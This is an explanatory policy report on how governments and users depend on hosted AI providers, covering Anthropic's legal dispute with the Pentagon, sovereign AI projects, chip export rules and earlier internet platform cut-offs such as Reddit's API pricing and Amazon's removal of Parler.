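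### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Providers can also refuse a government. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon later wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

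When the talks failed, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these actions, taken on 27 February and 3 March 2026, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

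Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. They reached opposite results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | For Anthropic, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, August | For the government, two votes to one, 25 September |
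| Does the statute require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To retaliate for Anthropic's public statements | Because contract talks had failed |

The California court called the government's evidence "slim" and, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026), called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The Washington court deferred much more to the government. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the statute in his favour because the case concerned national security. The majority thought it was enough that the government had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible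 operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority's reasoning resembles the critics' case against hosted access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic could manipulate Claude, because it had trained the model and could in theory push updates. They accepted this even though the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its special version, ClaudeGov, after deployment. The US military objected to a supplier that might change the model or refuse a request, which is the same problem the tax adviser has with her provider, although she has no power to blacklist it.

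Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced the designation first and found reasons afterwards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed the request. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). While the ruling stands, contractors may have to report where they use Claude in government work, and to stop if the Pentagon tells them to.

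Anthropic risked a great deal of business to keep its two limits, so a provider can resist even its own government. But this gives the public only limited protection, because another company can sell the Pentagon what Anthropic won't, and people who fear surveillance have no say in which limits a provider defends. It is also easier to refuse a customer than to defy an order to stop serving one. Anthropic argued with the Pentagon for months but complied with the Commerce Department's letter within hours.

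### What governments can do about published weights

A government cannot disable copies of a model on other people's computers by sending the developer a letter, but it can still make an open model harder to get and use. The table compares the effects of several measures.

| Government measure | Closed hosted model | Open weights hosted by another firm | Copy on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
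| Order the host to stop | Ends access for everyone the order covers | Ends access at that firm; a host in another country may continue | No effect |
| Demand records from the host | Reveals whatever the provider has kept | Reveals whatever the host has kept | No records to demand, so officials must go to the user |
| Make a download site remove the model | No effect | Little effect on hosts that already have the files | Existing copies keep working; new users must look elsewhere |
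| Exclude the model from public contracts | Contractors must stop using it for that work | Same | Same, but violations are harder to detect |
| Restrict sales of chips | Limits how many users the provider can serve | Limits how many users the host can serve | Existing machines keep working; new ones cost more |

A government could also make it a crime to possess a particular model, but it would then have to find and prosecute the people who had it.

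In 2026 American officials considered several measures against Chinese open models. Lawfare reports that one proposal would hold companies liable for hosting them, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions were "on the table". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) notes that the White House presented the models as a trade problem, much like cheap goods dumped on a foreign market. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations wrote to oppose broad restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

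Making hosts liable would affect far more people than banning downloads, because most people use large open models through a host. A customer of an American host could lose access to GLM 5.2 as suddenly as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5.

Some models already in circulation are capable of serious harm. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a test in which the British and American governments' AI institutes had models attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open model, completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so in six or seven. The American government took Mythos 5 off the market in an evening, but it cannot take K3 back from everyone who has downloaded it. This protects users from arbitrary orders, but it also protects criminals when an order is justified.

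A government has the most control over a model before its weights are published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Gomes points out that the Biden administration's 2025 rule exempted published weights. A future rule could forbid publication, but American courts might treat that as a limit on speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build speech protections into any licensing system.

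### Whether a statute would remove the worry

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein and Froman also want Congress to legislate. Clear, published criteria and quick, independent review would address the complaint that the June order was arbitrary.

Hoefer describes two possible tests for restricting a model. The first is whether the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, and the second is only whether it has a dangerous capability. If four models on sale can find the same kind of software flaw, officials would probably restrict none of them under the first test but could restrict all four under the second. The second test is easier to apply and allows officials to act before a capability spreads, but nearly every frontier model might fail it. The government's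 Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests leading models, so in Hoefer's view the missing piece is a published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

Independent review can also come too late. Anthropic won its first ruling in California 23 days after Hegseth's formal designation, and the Washington court took 206 days to decide. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A court could help in a similar case only if it could suspend an order within days. The Pentagon dispute also shows how much depends on a statute's wording, since two courts reviewed closely related decisions under different statutes, only one of which required a bad motive.

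If Congress passes such a law, its first few years should show whether it works. The fear of arbitrary shutdowns would be much weaker if reviewers quickly overturned some orders and officials treated models with similar test results alike, regardless of their developers' relations with the White House. Officials would also have to put requests like the one about GPT-5.6 in writing, so that a court could examine them. If judges accepted every order as reasonable, or companies kept delaying products after private requests, the law would have changed little for users.

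Foreign users would have less protection even under a good law. The adviser in Lyon cannot vote for the Congress that would write the criteria, and she might have no right to challenge an order in an American court. This helps explain why some European lawmakers responded to the June shutdown by calling for AI that the US government cannot switch off.

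## National dependence on foreign AI providers

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, the French government had no more say in the decision than an individual user. Many governments now want sovereign AI, which a state can run and govern without a foreign provider's continuing consent. Few of them produce the most capable models or the chips those models run on, so most have to work out how much power they can have over AI made elsewhere.

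The number of national AI projects is a poor measure of how much countries depend on foreign providers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts government-backed projects that serve national strategic interests and put substantial public money into domestic computing, models or data. Its count grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 across 67 countries in mid-2026, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). But CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that more than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those involve an American company. About half of the projects therefore rely at least partly on American companies.

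### Layers of control

Woodward and Rogoyski ask which capabilities a state controls, at which layer of the technology, and at what cost, rather than treating sovereignty as a single condition. The table gives rough answers for three kinds of state, excluding the United States and China, which dominate AI computing.

| Layer | Small state | Middle power, such as the UK or South Korea | Large power, such as the EU acting together |
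|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Imports them | Imports most of them | Imports most of them, but makes the machines that print the best ones |
| Data centres | A share in a regional centre | Several of its own, with imported chips | Very large ones, with imported chips |
| Training | Adapts a foreign model | Trains its own models, behind the frontier | Trains larger models, still behind the frontier |
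| Weights | Can store any published model | Same | Same |
| Inference | Sensitive government work | Government and critical infrastructure | Much of the public sector and some of industry |
| Data | Decides which records may leave the country | Same, and can build national datasets | Same, on a larger scale |
| Law | Binds its own agencies and firms | Same, with some influence over foreign providers | Can demand concessions in return for access to its market |

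A country may not control the data centres on its soil. In *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu consider how much AI computing a country has on its territory, and the nationality of the companies that own it and of those that supply the chips. If Amazon owns a data centre in Frankfurt and fills it with Nvidia chips, the centre is in Germany, but its owner and chip supplier are American.

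A census of nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market found 132 clusters of data centres with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The United States had 26, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had domestically owned clusters on their own territory. The census left out smaller local companies, so some countries probably have more computing of their own than it shows.

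Ownership matters because American law can oblige an American company to hand over data stored anywhere in the world. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 775 data centres outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and concluded that building data centres locally does not guarantee digital sovereignty if foreign entities run them. Avoiding American operators is hard because the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, by the World Bank's estimate.

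Most countries fall furthest short in training models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If a government matched a $300 million run today and that trend continued, it would need about $3.7 billion to match the frontier in two years. But a determined state can nearly always afford to reproduce an older frontier model, because better methods alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same $300 million model would cost under $40 million to reproduce after two years.

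Running models costs far less than competing to build them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs single-digit millions, and a team to test models and train staff costs tens of millions a year.

States can gain control over data even more easily, because it comes mainly from legislation. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) uses the term "interdependence sovereignty" for a state's ability to regulate what crosses its borders, including information. A law against sending medical records abroad can protect patients from foreign surveillance, but it does not help a hospital whose foreign provider withdraws the model.

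### How governments responded to the June shutdown

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned after the shutdown that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In February, before the shutdown, CNAS (2026) wrote that many countries developing AI were already hedging against the possibility that the US government would restrict access or use their dependence as leverage.

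Figures on national projects do not yet show whether the June shutdown had any effect. Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, compared with 51 in the previous six months. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between the April and August editions of the CNAS index. But the August edition covers projects only up to June, so governments made nearly all of these decisions before the shutdown.

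Open-weight developers' share of tokens on Vercel's service more than tripled between April and July, but it is hard to say why. Some customers may have wanted a model that no government could withdraw, and open models were also much cheaper. Vercel's totals do not show what European governments did. Anthropic still received most of the spending in July, so many customers evidently kept paying the company whose model they had just lost.

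American companies quickly saw a market in these worries. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI that give customers more domestic control over infrastructure, data and how models are run. A German ministry can use such a product to store its files in Germany, but the product could not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order bound Anthropic itself. Firms that used the model through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else.

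Purchasing rules could have more effect than speeches or marketing. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four tiers of requirements for European ownership and location, depending on how sensitive the work is. The act is meant to keep non-EU companies from running the cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. The US government wants similar protection. On 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic, the president issued a memorandum directing US national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

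Governments could show that their behaviour has changed by publishing the share of critical work that runs on models they hold themselves. They could also stop using a foreign provider for a day and report what stopped working.

### National models and what they achieve

Switzerland has one of the most open national models. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with its weights, training data and code. Apertus is well behind frontier models, but the canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout. Officials can therefore translate tax files or court papers without sending them to a foreign company.

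South Korea has trained a much larger model, A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters and works mainly in Korean. A group led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built it as part of a government programme and published the weights under a licence that allows commercial use. Training took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips, or 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, that comes to between $5 million and $8 million. The whole programme cost more, since this excludes staff, data and failed experiments. But the estimate suggests that a middle power can afford to train a large model if a supplier will sell it the chips.

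Mistral, a French company, comes closest to being a European rival to OpenAI. It sells hosted models and also publishes some of its weights, which national projects elsewhere have built on. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by the Dutch company ASML. Anthropic raised about thirty times as much in one round in May 2026. Mistral is subject to French law, which is a gain for the adviser in Lyon, but it still has a provider's usual powers over customers who use its hosted service.

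The number of national models trained from scratch more than doubled between the end of 2024 and June 2026, to 21. About two-thirds of such models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. CNAS says all of them lag far behind the frontier. They seem most useful for work like Ticino's, where secrecy or a neglected language matters more than ability. They would be less useful to a bank facing attackers who use the newest models.

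### Running a foreign model at home

Most countries that want their own model start with weights trained by another developer. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, 14 use Meta's Llama. Almost no national projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries, including Egypt, Singapore and Thailand, now do.

A stored copy of a model's weights protects a government only if the government has the machines to run the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving Kimi K3, far more than are needed to hold its weights in memory. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights locally and build enough computing capacity to run them. They also suggest using at least two hosted suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and regularly practising the switch to the local model. During a shutdown like the one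 in June, a ministry would then still have a model to use, though a worse one.

This fallback still depends on someone publishing newer models, and Beijing or Washington could restrict their release. A country that relies on both American hosted models and Chinese open ones has reduced its risk, but its access to future models still depends on two foreign governments.

### Chips and the November 2026 rule

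A country that runs all its own AI systems still has to buy chips. Nvidia supplies them for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released its rule on remote access to advanced chips, which shows how the United States can keep control of chips after they are sold.

The rule targets Chinese companies that rent processors abroad because they cannot lawfully buy them. Suppose a data centre in France owns 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It can rent 700 of them to a Chinese-owned firm and stay below the rule's limit of roughly 760, but renting out another 100 requires American permission, even though the chips may have been in France for years. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that installed chips can need a new authorisation when their use changes.

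The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. A data centre must also tell its chip supplier enough about who owns its customers, or the supplier must assume a licence is required. The French company therefore has to share information about its customers to get its next delivery.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which brings the number of countries under such controls to about 45. It makes an exception for American companies that file reports. A Brazilian ministry now needs US approval to get chips for a sovereign data centre, but an American company building a data centre in Brazil may not.

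Even so, dependence on chips is less immediate than dependence on a hosted model. The rule does not let American officials switch off a processor in São Paulo, and it does not stop France from running its hospitals' AI on chips it already has. A government that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones for years, though its capacity would fall behind. It would have time to look for another supplier, and Anthropic's customers did not have that time in June.

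But the legal position of chip owners can change quickly. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, in the US Commerce Department's view, renting such computing to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, although many in the industry had thought it was allowed. Data centres that rented it out believing this was legal may therefore have broken the rules.

### Promises of access between allies

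Governments can also ask producer countries for a guarantee of access. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend agreements like those countries use for energy and defence supplies. The producer country would publish its criteria for restricting a model, consult its allies before acting, exempt them where possible and offer a remedy if it broke the agreement. Governments could negotiate such terms under an existing US programme. In April 2026 the programme began taking applications from groups of American companies that want federal support to sell chips, cloud services and models abroad as a package, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

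The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest with this strategy. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, and in return got a framework for a very large AI campus. Under the November rule, American officials will presume approval for most chip shipments to the UAE. The bargain has worked for chips, but it did not keep Fable 5 available in the UAE in June.

A country needs leverage to bargain for access to foreign AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* lists critical minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and a large market as possible sources, but warns that a country may be able to use each only once. For example, if the Netherlands blocked exports of ASML's chipmaking machines during a dispute over AI, ASML's customers would have a strong reason to finance a competitor. Small states with none of these assets would have to bargain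 as a group.

Satellite navigation shows why allies may not be satisfied with promises. For years the US military deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. It stopped in May 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. European governments built their own system, Galileo, despite having been American allies for half a century. Russia revived its system and China built one. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

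In 2007 the United States went beyond a promise and announced that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal. Europe continued with Galileo, which began service in 2016, partly out of distrust and partly because it had by then acquired industrial reasons to finish the project. An ally can still jam a signal over one region or change its policy after an election, whatever assurances it gave earlier.

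Suppose a sudden loss of frontier AI would cost a country $2 billion, and a fallback costing $100 million a year would reduce the damage to $500 million. The fallback saves $1.5 billion in a cut-off, so on average it pays for itself if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 6.7%. A guarantee that lowered that chance from 10% to 3% would seem to make the fallback unnecessary.

But the country cannot check the 3% figure. A cut-off is also most likely during a diplomatic crisis or a wave of cyberattacks, when losing the model does the most harm. If the damage were three times as high and the fallback still prevented three-quarters of it, the fallback would be worth buying at any chance of a cut-off above 2.2%, including 3%. A prudent government would therefore still pay for the fallback, although the guarantee is worth having.

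Galileo is better evidence that governments will try to build their own AI models than that they will succeed. GPS was a fairly stable service, so Europe could catch up through fifteen years of steady spending. A country that took fifteen years to match today's best AI model would end up with one that could not compete with newer ones. In July 2019, a fault on the ground took Galileo's signals offline for about a week. Most people noticed nothing, because their phones also used GPS. Europeans were safer with both systems than with either alone, which supports keeping domestic models as a fallback while still using foreign ones.

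### The case against self-sufficiency

Critics of sovereign AI argue that a country can waste a lot of money on independence and end up with worse AI. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The EU plans four or five data centres of about that size, but xAI's largest already has about 550,000 chips. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. Britain's publicly funded supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

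Money spent on a weak national model cannot be spent on anything else. If a health service spends $200 million on a model that doctors avoid because a foreign one is better, patients gain nothing from having a domestic model. The Tony Blair Institute, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite, expects states to fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI that is available. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that separate national systems can also be hard to connect and subject to different rules.

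These are strong arguments against trying to own every layer of AI production, which not even the United States manages, since it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. They are much weaker arguments against keeping a fallback. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries share just enough computing capacity to make their dependence reversible, without trying to match the two leading powers. A small state could then use the best foreign model every day and still have somewhere to run a local one if it lost access.

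Some critics regard the June shutdown as an aberration because it lasted only 18 days and American companies want their foreign revenue. The companies do want that revenue, but this did not stop the Commerce Department in June. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

### Power for the state or for its citizens

If a country stops depending on a foreign provider, its government may take the provider's place. A ministry that runs the national model has the same powers over citizens who use it as OpenAI has over its customers, and the state also has police and tax inspectors.

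Projects that CNAS counts as sovereign differ greatly in who can use them. Abu Dhabi's government has a $3.54 billion AI cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, intended mainly for government and regulated industries. The American company Oracle operates it, so the state has gained computing capacity without full independence. Ordinary residents have gained no control over it. The University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to build a shared system for African researchers, which it hopes will serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year. South Korea's A.X K1 model disperses control the most, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and keep it, even if a later government wants to withdraw it.

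Citizens of a democracy may prefer a domestic provider, because they can vote for the parliament that regulates it and challenge its decisions in their own courts. In a country that jails its critics, a journalist may be safer with a foreign model that her government cannot monitor or shut down. A ban on foreign AI in the name of sovereignty would remove that protection.

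## What earlier internet platforms did to those who depended on them

Companies have sold hosted AI for only a few years, so there is little history for judging how they will treat the people who depend on them. Social networks and cloud companies have a longer record, which critics often cite as a warning. In a well-known essay, *Why Decentralization Matters* (2018), the investor Chris Dixon argued that a young platform treats outside developers generously because their apps attract users, but starts taking money and customers from the developers once it has the users. Dixon has a stake in this claim because he backs blockchain networks, which he presents as the remedy.

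### Facebook's rules against rival apps

In a 2020 lawsuit, the US competition regulator, the FTC, alleged that from 2007 Facebook invited developers to build on its platform and gave them open access to its tools. *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc* (2021), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, summarises the allegations. One tool, Find Friends, let people who joined a new app see which of their Facebook friends already used it. Facebook also gained, because by July 2012 apps and websites were using another of its tools to share nearly a billion pieces of data with it a day.

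Facebook then tightened its rules. In 2011 it stopped apps that ran inside its website from promoting rival social platforms. In 2012 it barred developers from exporting user data to a competing network, and in 2013 from promoting any product that copied one of Facebook's core functions. That year it cut off Path, a network for small groups of friends, and several messaging apps. The FTC says that Circle, a local network, was gaining at least 600,000 users a day before it lost access to Find Friends and almost none afterward.

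Facebook blocked Vine, Twitter's video app, within hours of its launch in January 2013. When an executive proposed the block, Mark Zuckerberg replied "Yup, go for it", according to Engadget's *Facebook's internal documents show its ruthlessness* (2018). Airbnb, Lyft and Netflix, which did not compete with Facebook, had special access that year. Vine became popular anyway, and Twitter closed it a few years later. Path was sold to a Korean company and shut down in 2018.

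Facebook dropped the rule on core functions in December 2018, but developers had little legal protection while it was in force. The court held that even a monopolist may generally refuse to deal with rivals, because a duty to share could discourage companies from building anything worth sharing. A narrow exception applies only if the monopolist has dealt with the rival before, still sells the same thing to others, and is giving up short-term profit for no plausible reason except to destroy competition.

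Some of the 2013 cut-offs might have met those conditions, but the FTC sued seven years later, which was too late to get an injunction against them. Next TV's *Court Allows FTC's Facebook Antitrust Suit To Proceed* reports that the court later let the suit proceed over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but not over its platform rules. A brief published by the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the court had misapplied the law and that no single set of conditions applies to every refusal to deal.

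### Twitter's ban and Reddit's price

Independent programmers wrote some of the first phone apps for Twitter, before the company had its own. On 12 January 2023, less than three months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, people began reporting that apps such as Tweetbot had stopped working, according to Gizmodo. Twitter had given no warning. Five days later it said it was enforcing "long-standing API rules", but did not say which.

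On 19 January 2023, Twitter banned developers from using its API to build a substitute for its own apps, a week after it had cut off apps of this kind. The ban was the only substantive change to a 5,000-word agreement, according to Engadget's *Twitter’s new developer terms ban third-party clients* (2023). The makers of Twitterrific withdrew their app. Tweetbot's makers turned to Ivory, a similar app for Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. They could reuse their skills and some of their code, but their customers' Twitter followers stayed on Twitter. In February Twitter announced that it would also end free API access, and it introduced new paid plans in March.

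Reddit restricted outside apps by charging for its API rather than banning them. Christian Selig, who developed the Reddit app Apollo alone, had used the API free for eight years. In April 2023 Reddit said it would start charging, and promised him "equitable pricing based in reality", according to BGR (2023). It later set the price at 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so Selig would have owed about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year.

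The bill looks less prohibitive when divided among Apollo's users. Reddit put their average use at 345 requests a day, which would cost about $2.50 a month per user. Selig might have charged them that, but Reddit gave him only 30 days between announcing the price and starting to charge. He said the short notice did more harm than the price itself, according to *Apollo Shutting Down June 30th* (2023). BetaKit's *Canadian app Apollo to shut down amid user protest* reports that more than 6,000 Reddit communities planned to close temporarily in protest. Reddit kept its price, and Apollo closed on 30 June.

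Reddit said 98% of apps would keep free access because they made no money and stayed below its usage limit, according to Fortune (2023). Reddit also exempted moderators' tools and some apps for disabled people. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had a reasonable complaint that AI companies were training models on Reddit's posts without paying.

All three companies restricted access after they had become large, as Dixon's claim predicts. But Facebook and Reddit left most developers alone and acted against those who competed with them or used the most data. Twitter came closest to withdrawing access from everyone, under a new owner who had put it heavily in debt, so its finances may explain the decision better than its size does.

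### Amazon's removal of WikiLeaks and Parler

In late 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables and moved to Amazon's cloud to withstand attacks meant to overload its site. Senator Joe Lieberman called on the government to shut the site down. On 1 December, Amazon told his staff that it had stopped hosting WikiLeaks, and he urged every other host to do the same, according to PBS NewsHour's *WikiLeaks Booted by Amazon, But Site Lives On* (2010).

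Amazon said the decision was its own. According to *Amazon's Wikileaks Takedown* (2010), its terms required customers to control the rights to their content and not to cause injury, and WikiLeaks plainly did not own the cables. Outsiders cannot tell how much the senator's pressure mattered. Data Center Knowledge reported that WikiLeaks moved to hosts in Sweden and France, where its pages loaded well. Visa and MasterCard also cut off WikiLeaks, and they were much harder to replace.

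Amazon hosted Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend hosting the following night because Parler was not removing posts that encouraged violence. Parler had 15 million accounts and a backlog of about 26,000 such posts. It sued Amazon the morning after the shutdown.

In *Parler LLC v. Amazon Web Services, Inc.*, Parler pointed to a clause in its contract that gave a customer 30 days to fix a serious breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein observed that the next clause let Amazon end the contract immediately if it had the right to suspend the service, and that any breach gave it that right. Parler did not deny being in breach. In a preliminary ruling, Rothstein found that Parler's contract claim was unlikely to succeed and refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

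Parler put up a bare-bones page within days, but its network stayed offline for five weeks, until 15 February. WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* reports that it returned with a new host and a promise to remove posts that incite violence. SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021) reports that its older posts were missing. Amazon had therefore changed how Parler treated its users. Many people would welcome this change, but a host could use the same power to make a publisher drop a story.

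### Adobe and the sanctions on Venezuela

In August 2019 President Trump ordered sanctions on Venezuela's government. Two months later Adobe, which makes Photoshop, announced that it would deactivate every account in the country on 28 October and give no refunds. Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) points out that the order covered the government's property, not dealings with private citizens. Adobe may have been unable to separate government users from private ones, or may have thought it safer to cut off everyone. Anthropic likewise went further than the order it was responding to when it shut down Fable 5 for all users in 2026.

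Adobe had stopped selling permanent licences in 2013, so a designer in Caracas could not buy a copy that would keep working after a subscription ended. Thacker (2019) reports in *Adobe to refund Venezuelan users affected by US sanctions* that Adobe soon agreed to pay refunds. By the end of October, the US government had granted Adobe a licence to keep serving Venezuela. Adobe promised to restore any lost accounts within a week and gave subscribers 90 free days. The harm was small in the end, but customers spent about three weeks expecting to lose their tools, and their access depended on negotiations between Adobe and the US government.

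### Research on the effects

Twitter's 2023 API changes disrupted academic research. From January 2021 the company had let approved researchers collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. The $100-a-month plan it introduced in March 2023 allowed 10,000. In a survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, reported by Reuters, researchers listed 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms. Researchers whose work had suffered were probably more likely to respond, so the survey doesn't show what share of all research was affected.

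Research on firms mostly concerns platforms that copy developers' products rather than platforms that cut developers off. Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) found in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses* that when Google seemed likely to enter a market for Android apps, developers in that market improved their apps less and raised prices. They moved their effort to new apps and to markets that Google was not threatening.

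By contrast, Jens Foerderer and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found that the launch of Google Photos made rival photography apps about 10% more likely to release major updates, perhaps because Google's entry drew attention to such apps. In both cases developers kept access to Android, so they could improve their products or make different ones, neither of which Apollo could do without Reddit's data.

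### When dependence proved mild

Many people depend on an internet company for years without trouble. A bakery that owns its domain name can move its website and email to another host, because every host uses the same standards. Customers keep writing to the same address and may never notice the move. Someone with a free Gmail address has less protection, since the address belongs to Google.

Large cloud companies also give long notice when they end a product. Google's cloud terms, for example, promise at least 12 months. But these promises don't apply when a customer is accused of a breach, as Parler was, and it got about a day's notice.

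The table compares the cases by whether the supplier competed with the people it cut off, how much notice they had, and whether they could replace what they lost.

| Case | Did the supplier compete with them? | Notice | Could they replace what they lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and rival apps | Yes | None that is known for Vine | No, because only Facebook had its users' friend lists |
| Twitter and third-party apps | Yes | None | No |
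| Reddit and Apollo | Yes | 30 days | No |
| Amazon and WikiLeaks | No | None that is known | Yes, almost at once |
| Amazon and Parler | No | About a day | Yes, after five weeks |
| Adobe and Venezuelan users | No | About three weeks | Partly, with other companies' programs |
| A host and a bakery with its own domain | No | Depends on the contract | Yes |

Platforms seem more likely to act against developers who compete with them, but the harm to those developers depends more on whether they can move elsewhere. Amazon dropped WikiLeaks and Parler even though it had no competing product to protect, and both found new hosts. Developers who lost access to Facebook, Twitter or Reddit could not get the same users and posts anywhere else.

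Contracts and laws mainly affect how much time people have to adjust and whether they can object. A long contract helps little if the supplier can end it immediately for any breach. Legal duties also need enforcement. EU law requires very large platforms to share some data with researchers, but the European Commission did not fine X (formerly Twitter) until December 2025, partly for obstructing that access.

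Six cases that made the news cannot show how often platforms withdraw access, because the small businesses that depend on platforms rarely make the news. A better test would take several hundred APIs that were open to outside developers in a given year, such as 2015, and record which ones their owners later closed, restricted or made much more expensive. If owners who competed with their developers did this no more often than other owners, competition would be a poor warning sign.

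### How far the comparison holds for AI

Language models are easier to replace than social networks. Apollo was useless without Reddit because Reddit had the posts and the people who wrote them. A tax adviser who wants a letter drafted doesn't need to use the same model as her friends. Developers on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit also mostly paid nothing for access. AI companies charge for each token sent through their APIs, so they lose revenue when they cut a customer off. Free users of ChatGPT are in a weaker position, since OpenAI could limit their use as Reddit limited Apollo's.

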